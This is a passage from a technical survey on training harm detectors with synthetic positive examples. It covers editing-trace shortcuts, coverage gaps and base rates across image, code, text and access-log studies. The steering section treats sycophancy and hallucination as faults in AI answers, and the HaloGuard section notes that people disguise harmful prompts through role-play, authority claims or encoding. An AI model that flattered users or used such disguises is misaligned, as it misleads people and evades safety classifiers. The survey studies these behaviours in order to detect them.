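### When one class is real and the rest are synthetic

Classifiers for rare harms are usually trained on real negatives and synthetic positives. An experiment on everyday objects shows how networks can use that difference. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, trained three networks to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. All the training pictures came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and all the test pictures were real photographs. The networks did worst on frogs, so the researchers replaced the generated frogs with real ones and left the other nine classes unchanged.

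Frog recall rose by 66 to 92 percentage points, depending on the network. But frog precision fell by 42 to 69 points, because the networks labelled many real photographs of other classes as frogs. Recall for each of the other classes fell, by as much as 35 points for birds and dogs. Paxton and colleagues describe this as disrupting the balance of learning. A more specific explanation is that only the frog images in training were real, so the networks learned to associate the qualities of real photographs with frogs.

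If the networks did learn this, then for a harm detector trained with real images only as negatives, every real photograph would have a feature that points to "harmless", including photographs of the harm. The effect was partial here, since the other classes kept most of their recall, but these classes also look very different from one another. If a harm closely resembled its harmless counterpart, a network would have fewer visual differences to outweigh the signs of a real photograph.

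Adding real photographs to all ten classes worked much better. Once real photographs made up 30% to 40% of each class, the networks did about as well as those trained entirely on real data. This requires real examples of every class, which developers of rare-harm detectors don't have. Pictures from a different generator trained the networks nearly as well as real ones, so the quality of the synthetic data matters too.

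### Baggage scans

A detector for X-ray scans learned much of what it needed from edited positives. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* uses 7,603 real scans of bags that contained firearms, firearm parts or knives, and the same number of composites, made by inserting images of 123 separate items into 3,366 harmless scans. The software rotated each item, chose a random place inside the bag and removed pixels that would have looked too bright there.

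They then trained detectors on real scans, on composites, or on an equal mixture of the two with the same total size. The table shows the best detector's mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the three kinds of item. To score well, a detector had to name each item and mark its position.

| Training scans | Tested on real scans | Tested on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.88 | 0.91 |
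| Composite | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half real, half composite | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The detector trained on composites did not depend wholly on traces of pasting, because it still worked on real scans, which have no pasted items. It scored 0.78, only 0.10 below the detector trained on real scans. The score fell more for knives, from 0.85 to 0.66, than for firearms, from 0.91 to 0.86. A missing trace would probably have affected both about equally.

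The researchers suggest a simpler cause, that the 123 items were not varied enough. Some of the knives the detector missed looked very different from those in the composites. This is a distribution mismatch in the harm itself, and a developer could reduce it by collecting more knives. Testing on composite scans did not reveal the mismatch, because detectors trained on real scans and detectors trained on composites both scored 0.91.

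The task's design may have protected the detector from the worst shortcut, which was classifying items by their editing traces. All three kinds of item went through the same software, so the detector could not use traces of pasting to tell a knife from a firearm and had to learn their shapes. The traces could still have helped it locate items. The experiment doesn't show that the detector ignored them, because nobody tested it with the traces removed.

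More recent work mostly adds synthetic scans to a full set of real ones. In *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection*, a detector trained on about 29,000 real scans had a mean average precision of 68.4% on other real scans. Adding composites raised this to 69.0%, and adding scans with generated items painted into real bags raised it to 70.7%. Detection of guns and sprayers improved most, by about 7 points each.

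Two comparison methods generated the whole scan, including the bag, and lowered the score to about 65%. The researchers attribute this to generated backgrounds that differed too much from real baggage. The painted items were also too clear at first, since other objects often block the view in real bags, and partly covering the items brought a small further gain. The researchers always mixed in real scans to limit the effect of such differences, so their results provide little evidence about a detector trained on synthetic positives alone.

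### BugNIST and the effect of surroundings

Composites can also fail when the pasted object is accurate. In *BugNIST*, Jensen, Dahl and colleagues (2023) made 3D X-ray scans of 9,154 individual insects and other small animals of 12 types. They also scanned 388 real mixtures, each with several of these animals packed among materials such as leaves, cotton, shredded paper and wood shavings. Annotators marked the position and type of all the animals in the mixtures, about 5,000 in total.

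The researchers made 300 synthetic mixtures by placing the individual scans at random positions in an empty volume, with about 32 animals in each. They made another 300 with about 64 animals each in a smaller space, because the animals in the real mixtures touch each other. They trained three detectors on these data and tested them on the real mixtures.

On synthetic mixtures, two detectors had a mean average precision between 0.49 and 0.75. The third, Faster R-CNN, scored no more than 0.05. On real mixtures, Jensen and colleagues used the F-score, which is not directly comparable. After training on the less crowded mixtures, the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.68 when they only had to find the animals. When they also had to classify them by type, no detector scored above 0.16 with any training set.

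The three detectors had a recall of 80% to 83% for finding the animals, but only 14% to 19% for both finding and correctly naming them. A separate classifier was 97% accurate on individual scans, so the types themselves were not hard to recognise. Faster R-CNN was the worst detector on synthetic mixtures but scored highest on real ones, so the synthetic scores would have been misleading for choosing a detector.

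In the baggage experiment, the inserted knives differed from the knives in the test scans. Jensen and colleagues largely avoided that problem by using the same scanner and settings for the individual animals and the mixtures. Some animals bent differently when packed together, but the main change was in their surroundings. The software that built the synthetic mixtures also smoothed each scan and removed its faintest parts, which could have left an editing trace. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of that processing from those of the missing leaves and wood shavings.

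## Whether scores on synthetic text and code carry over to real cases

When a programmer fixes a bug, the project's history keeps the code from before and after the change, so researchers can collect hundreds of real bugs. They can also make artificial bugs by altering correct code. This lets them train a detector on artificial bugs and compare its scores on artificial and real ones.

### Injected bugs and real bugs

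*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) first examines variable misuse, a bug in which the programmer uses the wrong variable. Software can inject this bug by replacing a variable in a correct function with another chosen at random. The researchers fine-tuned CuBERT, a language model pre-trained on source code, on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with injected bugs.

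The detector was close to perfect on held-out functions with injected bugs. When the researchers replaced the injected test bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7 points and recall by 56. Because bugs are rare in practice, they then added a large amount of correct code, and precision dropped to 3%.

Swapping the bugs changed only the positives, and adding correct code changed only how common they were, so the two effects can be separated. Results for another detector from the paper, also trained only on injected bugs, show the size of each. On a test set of 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions, it had a recall of 35% and a precision of 3.4%. That means it found 119 bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions, a false-positive rate of 5.4%. On a balanced test set, the same rates would give a precision of 87%. Even if it had found every bug, with the same false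 positives, its precision on the realistic set would have been only 9%. Most of the lost precision therefore comes from the rarity of bugs, while the lost recall comes from the difference between injected and real bugs.

The fall in recall is striking because random injection could in principle have produced any of the real bugs in the test set. The researchers found these bugs by searching project histories for changes that matched the rewriting rules used in injection. But random injection would have produced them in different proportions. It often puts a variable where it makes no sense, so its bugs tend to look less plausible than programmers' mistakes, and the detector had probably learned to find the implausible ones.

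Choosing the injected bugs more carefully helped only a little. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a bug selector alongside the detector. When He and colleagues trained another type of network on BugLab's bugs, it found 51% of real variable misuses, compared with 36% after training on randomly chosen ones, but precision stayed at about 1%.

### What a few hundred real bugs add

To reduce both losses, He and colleagues trained detectors in two phases. The first phase used about 147,000 correct functions and a buggy copy of each. Because each function differs so little from its buggy copy, the researchers added a penalty for representing the two similarly inside the network. The second phase used 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions.

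They also multiplied the usual log loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. When *p* is 0.9, the example counts for only 1% of its normal weight. This stops thousands of easy, correct functions from outweighing the few buggy ones.

The table compares this method with four simpler ones, all tested on real bugs occurring at a realistic rate. The researchers also ran the comparison for wrong-operator bugs, such as "<" in place of "<=".

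| Training data | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs, rare | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both of these mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, balanced, then injected bugs, rare | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
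| Injected bugs, balanced, then real bugs, rare | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

A developer with no real positive examples could use only the methods in the first and fourth rows. Making the injected bugs rare in the second phase raised precision on variable misuse about tenfold, but the detector then found only 21 of the 336 bugs. With real bugs in that phase, it found 46 and raised fewer false alarms. The difference was larger for wrong-operator bugs, where using real bugs raised the number found from 29 to 216 out of 491.

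Injected bugs were still useful. Without them, the variable-misuse detector never flagged anything, because the 626 real positives were too few to learn from. The network seems to have learned which features matter from the injected bugs, and then which combinations of those features occur in practice from the real ones.

The researchers also ran the finished variable-misuse detector on 1,118 repositories not used for training and read 100 of its 427 warnings. They counted 50 bugs, 10 lesser problems with the code and 40 false alarms. If the lesser problems count as correct warnings, precision was 60%, close to the 65% on the test set. A test set with real bugs at a realistic rate therefore predicted performance in use fairly well. For a third detector, which looked for swapped function arguments, 80 of 100 warnings were false alarms.

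Poorly chosen negatives can create a shortcut even when nobody has injected bugs into the code. Habib and Pradel (2019) took the labels for *Neural Bug Finding* from an existing program that flags suspicious code. It warns, for example, about expressions that combine operators in a confusing order. If the negatives were a random sample of other functions, most would contain no such expression, and the network would learn to flag any expression with two operands. Habib and Pradel instead searched for harmless functions that used similar words and symbols to the buggy ones.

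### Injected vulnerabilities

Security vulnerabilities are harder to inject into code than a wrong variable, and recent systems use language models to write them. *AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 components, including language models and ordinary code-analysis tools, to choose where the flaw should go and to write, check and revise it. It produced the intended weakness in 91% to 95% of attempts, compared with 90% reported for an earlier system, VGX, and 82% for another, VulScribeR.

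The researchers added 5,000 vulnerabilities injected by AVIATOR to each of two training sets of real code and tested four kinds of detector on real code. The average F-score was 22% higher than without the additions, 25% higher than with VGX's examples and 3% higher than with VulScribeR's. The gain over VGX was larger than the gain over no additions, so VGX's examples evidently didn't help on average, although nearly all of them had correct labels. VulScribeR's examples had more label errors but helped much more. VGX mostly changes a single statement and covers 23 types of weakness, while AVIATOR covers 133. Variety seems to have mattered more here than a few more percentage points of label accuracy.

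These gains came from adding injected positives to real ones, so they don't show how a detector would do with injected positives alone. One test set also came from BigVul, whose labels are only 25% accurate according to an audit that Lbath and colleagues cite, so a higher score on it may partly reflect agreement with wrong labels. For many rare harms, experts would face a similar problem when labelling the real cases they could find.

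Other studies also suggest that injected or generated code helps most when it fills a known gap in the training data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) used simulated development work to generate examples of important vulnerability types that were scarce in its training data. Adding them raised a detector's score on a separate benchmark from 0.767 to 0.874. *RXSynth* (2026), which presents a collection of synthetic Java bugs, cites earlier work in which a small set of synthetic bugs, chosen for their closeness to real ones, beat a larger unfiltered set, though choosing them this way requires some real bugs for comparison. In another setting from that work, pre-training on the full synthetic set made the detector worse.

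Code written to demonstrate flaws can have more obvious problems as training data. A sample printed in *It Only Gets Worse* (2025), a study of vulnerability detectors, contains a variable called "dataBadBuffer". A network could do well on such samples by relying on the word "bad", then fail on code whose flaws were unintentional. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) began with training data from the Juliet test suite, a well-known collection of such code, and added increasing amounts of real code. Results on real code improved as its share of the training data grew.

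Some of the drop in scores on real cases would occur with real training data too. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, trained detectors on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Accuracy dropped by more than 35 points when conditions changed, most sharply when the test code came from other projects. The detectors often flagged patched code that resembled vulnerable training examples. They wrongly flagged 9.4% of the patched functions least at risk of this error and 58.8% of those most at risk. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) similarly found that detectors had limited success on vulnerabilities more recent than their training data. Synthetic training data therefore can't be blamed for the whole drop in score between synthetic and real cases. A fairer comparison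 would include a detector trained on real cases from a different source.

### Rule-edited summaries

Researchers have also used edited positives to detect factual errors in summaries written by language models. For FactCC, described in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took sentences from news articles and made them contradict the article by changing a name, number or pronoun, or by adding a negation. As control edits, they also paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and labelled the paraphrases consistent.

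The researchers then tested the classifier on real summaries from several models. Trained on edited positive examples, it detected errors in these summaries better than classifiers trained on two related tasks: checking whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence.

The advantage did not extend to every kind of summary. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple synthetic errors, such as swapping one name for another, were unlike those that models made on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that rephrase heavily. A model that compresses an article into one sentence may add a detail or connect two events wrongly. Detailed human labels on real errors were better training data. The edits in FactCC were correctly labelled, but they left out many of the errors that models make in this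 harder setting.

### Steered text

Deshpande and colleagues tested more directly whether synthetic positive examples can replace real ones, using examples that were generated rather than edited. The study covered four faults in AI answers: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity and unfaithfulness to a supplied document.

To steer a model, the researchers compared its internal activations on 128 pairs of faulty and acceptable responses. In the simplest version, they averaged the difference to get a vector **v**. While the model wrote, they replaced its activations **h** with

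**h** + λ**v**,

where a larger λ pushes the text further towards the fault. They then tested detectors trained with this text on original responses, both faulty and acceptable. For comparison, they trained other detectors on the real positives, and on responses from a model that they had simply prompted to misbehave.

| Fault | AUROC, real positives | AUROC, prompted positives | AUROC, best steered positives |
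|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Sycophancy | 94.4% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| Unfaithfulness | 76.8% | 62.0% | 69.7% |
| Toxicity | 92.6% | 83.6% | 81.4% |

The loss varied widely between faults. It was negligible for hallucination, but for sycophancy even the best steered set left a gap of 16 points. The last column is also too favorable, because it shows the best test-set result from many attempts, and a developer without real positives could not have known which attempt that was. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat simple prompting, and none did for toxicity.

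Responses that showed a fault more strongly did not always produce better detectors. A language model scored how strongly the responses showed each fault, and for two faults higher scores went with lower detector AUROC. The correlation was −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. For hallucination, raising the steering strength λ from 0.4 to 0.8 with one method lowered AUROC from 98.8% to 64.2%. The text also became much less coherent as λ rose. The detector could have learned to tell garbled responses from fluent ones without learning anything about hallucination, but the researchers did not test this.

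Stronger steering usually made the responses more alike. It also changed their length, mostly shortening them with a small model and lengthening them with a large one. Deshpande and colleagues warn that detectors may overfit to both changes. They recommend choosing configurations by a combined score for strength of the fault, coherence and diversity. For unfaithfulness, this score correlated with AUROC at only 0.10 to 0.27 when they steered every layer, but above 0.6 when they steered a single layer.

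The researchers replaced the real positives with steered ones because, when they had added steered text to the real positives, even poor steered text left the detector about as good as before. A good result from mixing real and synthetic positives is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic ones would work alone. Steering also needs some real examples. The 128 pairs and the tuning examples included 228 real faulty responses per concept, which is more than many developers of rare-harm detectors could get.

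### Generated cyberbullying

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) obtained one of the more favourable results for synthetic text. They wanted a cyberbullying detector small enough to run on a child's phone, but real messages are hard to collect because bullying often happens in closed groups and researchers need parents' consent. For human data, they used English translations of messages from Italian students who had acted out bullying scenarios in WhatsApp groups. For synthetic data, they asked three language models to write group chats based on the same scenarios.

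Researchers trained BERT separately on messages written by students and messages written by Llama, then tested it on 439 of the students' messages, of which 30.3% were harmful. Accuracy was 81.5% after training on the students' messages and 75.8% after training on twice as many Llama messages. The researchers describe the two results as close.

The gap looks larger when compared with a baseline of calling every message harmless, which would be 69.7% accurate on this test set. Training on human data improved on that baseline by 11.8 points, and training on Llama's messages improved on it by 6.1, about half as much. GPT-4o's messages gave 70.4% accuracy, hardly better than the baseline, and Grok-2's gave 54.2%. All three models have since been superseded, and newer ones might do better. But the spread between models is still a problem, because a developer needs real messages to find out which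 model's data to use.

The synthetic test score would have been misleading. Accuracy on held-out synthetic messages was often above 90%, while classifiers trained on the students' messages usually scored below 83% on held-out student messages. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the synthetic messages were less varied or expressed harm more plainly.

In this study, the same model wrote the harmful and harmless messages, often in the same conversation, so the shortfall must come mostly from what the messages contained and how accurate their labels were. Another experiment helps to separate these two causes. BERT reached 79.1% accuracy when trained on the students' real messages with labels from Llama. Using a model's labels lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and also replacing the real messages with synthetic ones lowered it by at least another 3.3.

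Both kinds of training data had an advantage in this comparison, because the human messages came from the same role-play as the test messages and the prompts for the synthetic ones described the same scenarios. A developer who didn't know what situations to expect might do worse than 75.8%. Because the students were acting, the study doesn't show how either classifier would do on real bullying.

*ToxiLab* (2024) found that toxic text from open models similarly lacked variety, and much of it was repetitive or overly blunt. Fine-tuning the generator on examples of hate, violence and sexual content raised the F-score of a sexual-content classifier from 0.53 to 0.84. Those examples did not cover self-harm, and the F-score of a self-harm classifier went from 0.56 to 0.54. Adding positive examples from a GPT model then raised it to 0.79, so a better source of synthetic text could make up for some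 of the missing real examples.

### Facade and mismatched access logs

Google's insider-threat detector, Facade, uses positive examples that nobody has written or edited. It represents each event in the company's logs as an action and a context (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024, *Facade*). The action is an employee's access to a document, database table or internal website, which the system represents by listing who has used that resource before. The context describes the employee's role and closest colleagues, based on sources such as meetings, code reviews and the management structure.

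Real events serve as negatives. The software makes each positive by pairing a real action with another employee's context, as if someone in payroll had opened an engineer's design file. Two networks turn the action and the context into vectors. Training moves the vectors of real pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. In use, an access is considered suspicious if its two vectors are far apart.

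The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, the ideal classifier ranks events by

P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) P(*c*)),

where *a* is the action and *c* the context. This quantity, called the lift, measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. The lower it is, the more suspicious the event. Suppose that 0.1% of all accesses are to a certain design file, but 5% of accesses by its engineers are. The lift is 50 for an engineer. If only 0.001% of payroll's accesses are to that file, the lift for someone in payroll is 0.01. A rarely used file doesn't look suspicious merely because it is rare.

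The lift is the inverse of the ratio *r*(*x*) from the likelihood-ratio argument, where *r*(*x*) has mismatched pairs in the numerator and real pairs in the denominator. Every action and every context comes from a real log and is about equally common in both classes, so neither the action alone nor the context alone can reveal the label.

The relation between the two halves of a pair can still show whether the pair is synthetic. The action and the context always belong to the same person in a real pair, but never in a mismatched one. If both halves contain a username, a network can tell the pairs apart by checking whether the usernames match. Kantchelian and colleagues show that such a network separates the training classes almost perfectly before it has learned anything else, yet gives every real access the same harmless score. Login cookies, browser details and matching timestamps could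 cause the same failure.

The researchers kept such clues out of the features and checked for others by testing on data from a later period and on people or resources excluded from training. This check can expose a network that has memorised particular employees, but it would not expose the username shortcut, because two copies of an unfamiliar username still match.

To test Facade, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. They chose their own targets and methods, so their behaviour did not come from the process that made the positive training examples. Investigators found about 1,000 actions from these simulated attacks among the ordinary activity of a company with more than 100,000 employees. If investigators could look into ten employees per day, the system would have found three or four of the attackers.

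That is a recall of 20% to 27%, but the false-positive rate is low enough for analysts to use Facade. Kantchelian and colleagues also report that Facade, which was trained only on recombined harmless data, uncovered several unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its introduction.

The method works because unusual access is a large part of what many insiders do. It can't catch an employee who steals files they need for their own job, because they would normally access those files. Producing more mismatched pairs of people and files would not help, because none of them are examples of this behaviour.

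### Separating trace, coverage and base rate

A detector can score worse on real cases than on synthetic ones because it relied on traces of the editing that produced the synthetic examples, because its positive examples covered too few forms of the harm, or because the harm is much rarer in use. Rarity lowers precision but doesn't affect recall, the false-positive rate or AUROC, so if any of those three gets worse on real cases, there must be another cause.

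| Study | Editing trace | Narrow coverage | Changed base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Unlikely to explain the loss | Measured by swapping in real bugs | Isolated by adding correct code |
| Lbath and colleagues | Not tested | Suggested by differences between injection methods | Not varied |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Possible, but not tested | Suggested by the loss of diversity | Cannot explain the loss in AUROC |
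| Kazemi and colleagues | Mostly ruled out | Likely, along with label errors | Not varied |
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Ruled out within each half, possible between them | Tested with 15 simulated attackers | Realistic, but not varied |

The lost recall on variable misuse is unlikely to come from a trace left by the injection software, because replacing one variable leaves none. If the software happened to make the same mistake as a programmer, the two functions would be identical. The injected and real bugs differ only in which mistakes occur and how often. Coverage here includes how often each type of mistake occurs as well as which types are present, and getting the proportions wrong was enough to reduce recall by more than half.

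A language model that writes vulnerabilities may also leave its own style in the code. AVIATOR balanced the injected positives in one of its two training sets with extra harmless functions that had not gone through the same system, so a detector could have used that style to identify the positives. Steered text has the same weakness. In both studies the synthetic positives also differ from real ones in content, so a lower score on real cases could come from the difference in style or the difference in content.

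To separate them, researchers would have to change the trace while keeping the content fixed, as Nebioglu and colleagues did when they restored the backgrounds of inpainted pictures. None of the five studies in the table did this for text or code. The studies measure how much performance drops on real or acted cases, and only the bug and cyberbullying experiments give good reason to attribute the drop to something other than the trace.

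## Whether treating both classes alike removes the shortcut

An editing trace predicts the label only because developers edit the positives and not the negatives. Control edits are meant to break that link by running harmless examples through the same tool while keeping them harmless. If the tool pastes knives into baggage scans, a control edit might paste in an umbrella. The trace of pasting then appears in both classes, but whether the classifier stops using it depends on how many negatives the developer edits.

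### How many negatives need a control edit

In the earlier worked example, the harm cue appears in 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. The tool leaves its trace on 98% of the examples it edits, and 2% of unedited examples have the same feature by chance. Suppose the developers now edit a share *q* of the negatives. The share of all negatives with the trace becomes

*t* = 0.98*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.02 + 0.96*q*.

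Finding the trace multiplies the odds of a positive by 0.98/*t*, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.02/(1 − *t*). The harm cue still multiplies the odds by 18 when it is present and by 1/9.5 when it is absent. The table shows the combined ratio for three values of *q*, and the ideal classifier flags any example with a ratio above 1.

| Harm cue | Trace | No negatives edited | Half edited | All edited |
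|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 882 | 35 | 18 |
| Absent | Present | 5.2 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Present | Absent | 0.37 | 0.72 | 18 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.11 |

When the developers edit half of the negatives, the best rule is to flag an example only if it has both the harm cue and the trace. This reduces false alarms on edited harmless items from 98% to 4.9%. But recall on real harms is 1.8%, no better than before, because real harms rarely have the trace and every unedited training example was harmless.

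The synthetic test set would not reveal the problem. On held-out data with the same mixture, this classifier has a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, which looks good.

For the harm cue to be enough without the trace, the third row has to rise above 1:

18 × 0.02/(1 − *t*) > 1, so *t* > 0.64 and *q* > 0.62/0.96 ≈ 0.65.

The developers therefore have to edit about 65% of the negatives. At that point, recall on real harms jumps from about 2% to 90%, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Editing more doesn't change the ideal classifier's decisions, but it may still matter for a real network. At 65%, the trace appears in 98% of positives and 64% of negatives, so a network that favours easy features could keep using it. The trace carries no information only when the developers edit all the negatives.

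The 65% figure depends on how reliably the tool leaves its trace. If it marked 99% of its edits, the developers would need to edit about 82% of the negatives. If it marked every edit, they would need to edit every negative. The classifier would then never see an example without the trace, so nothing in the training data would determine how it responds to real, unedited items. Developers could avoid this by varying the tool so that some edits leave no trace. If the tool processes whole files, they could also run every incoming item through it before classification.

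This calculation weights the two classes equally and treats the cue and the trace as independent within each class. It also assumes that control edits leave the trace as often as harmful edits do without adding or removing the harm cue, and that real harms contain the cue as often as the edited positives do.

Control edits worsen detection when actual harmful cases also carry the trace. Yermakov and colleagues' deepfake detector lost 6.5 points of AUROC when they labelled blended images as real, because most of the deepfakes it had to find were also blended.

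### Varied blending and pasted distractors

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) made an early attempt to neutralise a pasting trace in *Cut, Paste and Learn*. To train a detector to find particular household products, such as one brand of crisps, in photographs of kitchens, they cut the products out of existing pictures and pasted them into photographs of indoor scenes. With plain pasting, the detector concentrated on flaws at the borders of the pasted products and often failed to learn what the products looked like.

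They varied the border rather than trying to hide it, making three versions of each scene that differed only in how the software blended the edges. They then tested the detectors on real kitchen photographs.

| Training images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Pasted without blending | 65.9% |
| Poisson blending only | 58.4% |
| Gaussian blurring only | 68.9% |
| A mixture of all the blends | 72.4% |
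| The same scenes repeated with each blend | 73.7% |
| The same, with other objects pasted in as distractors | 76.2% |
| Real kitchen photographs | 86.3% |

Using only Poisson blending, which smooths the border, worked worse than not blending, so the benefit seems to come from variety rather than from a less visible border. However, Poisson blending also changes the lighting on an object and may have made some products harder to learn.

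The distractors are control edits. The same software pasted them into the images, but the detector was not supposed to report them, so a pasted border no longer meant that a target was present. Adding them raised the score by 2.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from the clutter itself, which made the images more like real kitchens.

The content of the pictures mattered at least as much as the trace. Repeating scenes with varied blending raised the score by 7.8 points over plain pasting, while leaving out scenes in which objects partly covered each other lowered it by 10.6. Even the best synthetic set scored about 10 points below real photographs, but those photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test images. On a second collection, the gap narrowed to 5.4 points.

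### Aligned real and generated images

Researchers who detect AI-generated pictures have a related problem. They want the classifier to find the traces a generator leaves, so any other difference between real and generated pictures is a shortcut. File format is a common one. If a dataset stores real photographs as JPEGs and generated pictures in an uncompressed format, a classifier can separate the two by recognising JPEG compression.

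In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious shortcut in Corvi, a leading detector. All of its generated training pictures were 256 pixels square, while many of the real ones were larger. During training, the software cropped each picture at random and resized the crop to 256 pixels. This shrank many crops of real pictures but never crops of generated ones, so the detector learned to associate shrinking with real photographs. When the researchers shrank some generated pictures, the detector's scores for them dropped sharply.

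To solve this, they made each generated example by passing a real photograph through a generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds it. The copy has the same size, shape and subject as the original and differs mainly in the traces left by rebuilding. They trained one detector on shuffled originals and copies, and another with each original and its copy in the same training batch, cropped identically.

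The clearest gain was on pictures from the Playground generator. Corvi detected 82.1% of them, the first new detector 94.9% and the one with paired batches 99.5%. After the researchers randomly compressed, blurred, recoloured and resized the test pictures, detection fell to 24.3%, 61.3% and 76.4%. The new detectors still classified more than 99% of real photographs correctly, so they were not simply flagging more pictures of every kind. They also needed less data. With only 1,000 training pictures per class and a false-positive rate of 5%, the first new detector found 83.4% of generated pictures, compared with 46.5% for Corvi.

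Alignment worked even when the training pictures looked nothing like the test images. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained another version of the detector on abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs, paired with rebuilt copies. It detected over 98% of unaltered pictures from each group of generators, but wrongly flagged about 15% of real photographs. For this task, the difference between the classes mattered more than what the pictures showed.

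*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) introduces B-Free, the detector that held up best when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the backgrounds of inpainted pictures. The paper compares several ways of matching generated pictures to real ones, using the same neural network throughout. The table gives average results on pictures from seven image generators and three social networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on generated ones.

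| Generated pictures used in training | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from captions of the real photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Real photographs rebuilt by an autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Real photographs regenerated by a full image generator | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| The same, plus versions with one object replaced | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| The same, plus more kinds of replacement and distortion | 99.3% | 96.4% |

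Moving from matched captions to matched pictures raised balanced accuracy by about 19 points but AUROC by only 1. The first detector already ranked generated pictures above real ones most of the time, but the usual threshold was in the wrong place. The worked example has the same pattern, with an AUROC above 90% and a recall of 2%. A developer could have used some real positives to correct the threshold, but matching the data mostly corrected it without them.

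The object replacements helped further. For each one, Guillaro and colleagues included a version with the original background restored, so the detector also trained on pictures in which only part had gone through the generator. Two standard ways of mixing training pictures together instead lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 78.6%.

Close matching can still leave or sometimes even create differences. Some of the real photographs in the Corvi and aligned training sets had WebP compression marks. The rebuilt copies did not fully reproduce these marks, so Sundara Rajan and colleagues' detector learned to treat the marks as a sign of a real photograph. Compressing generated pictures as WebP files made its scores drop drastically. The version trained on abstract patterns, which had no such marks, was much less affected.

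*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) shows that rebuilt pictures can closely match the originals pixel by pixel and still differ noticeably in their finest detail, which a detector can exploit. The paper's method matches both the pixels and the fine detail. But *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that detectors can still overfit to unidentified shortcuts after such corrections.

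These studies are good evidence that matching removes unwanted differences in size, format and subject. They don't show that it removes the editing trace, because their detectors were meant to find that trace. If the developer of a harm detector copied the method and rebuilt only the positives, this would remove the other cues and make the trace more useful to the classifier. To prevent this, the developer would have to pass the negatives through the autoencoder too.

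### Matched prompts in HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* is a large-scale attempt to treat both classes of text alike. Its training set has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary. The developers tried to balance several traces at once.

- **Style.** A language model writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin in a single call. It imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing message, so that neither twin looks more artificial than the other.
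- **Length.** Models tend to write more than the developers ask for, so the system requests shorter prompts to compensate. It also keeps some very short, fragmentary ones.
- **Disguises.** People often hide harmful requests in role-play, claims of authority or encoded text. The system applies the same disguises to harmless prompts, which makes these control edits.
- **Language.** The system translates both members of each pair from English into 46 other languages.

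The developers added the last rule after an early version mistakenly translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The developers report an average F-score across seven public benchmarks of 90.9 for the smaller HaloGuard model and 92.1 for the larger one. The best competing system in their comparison scored 87.0. But the competitors differ from HaloGuard in their underlying models and most of their training data, and the developers did not train a version of HaloGuard without the pairs. So the scores don't show how much the pairing contributed, or whether the style and length controls had any effect.

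HaloGuard's developers also had an advantage that developers working on rare harms would lack. Many of the messages they imitated came from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks, and these include harmful examples. The developers kept the test portions out, but the training prompts would still have resembled the test prompts in style.

The language results are more informative because they concern a trace that the developers knew about and tried to balance. In the developers' own multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 22.9% in languages written in Arabic script. For these groups, a non-Latin script no longer seems to make the model more likely to flag a harmless prompt. But the rate was 68.5% for Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian ones. The developers call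 the correction only partial.

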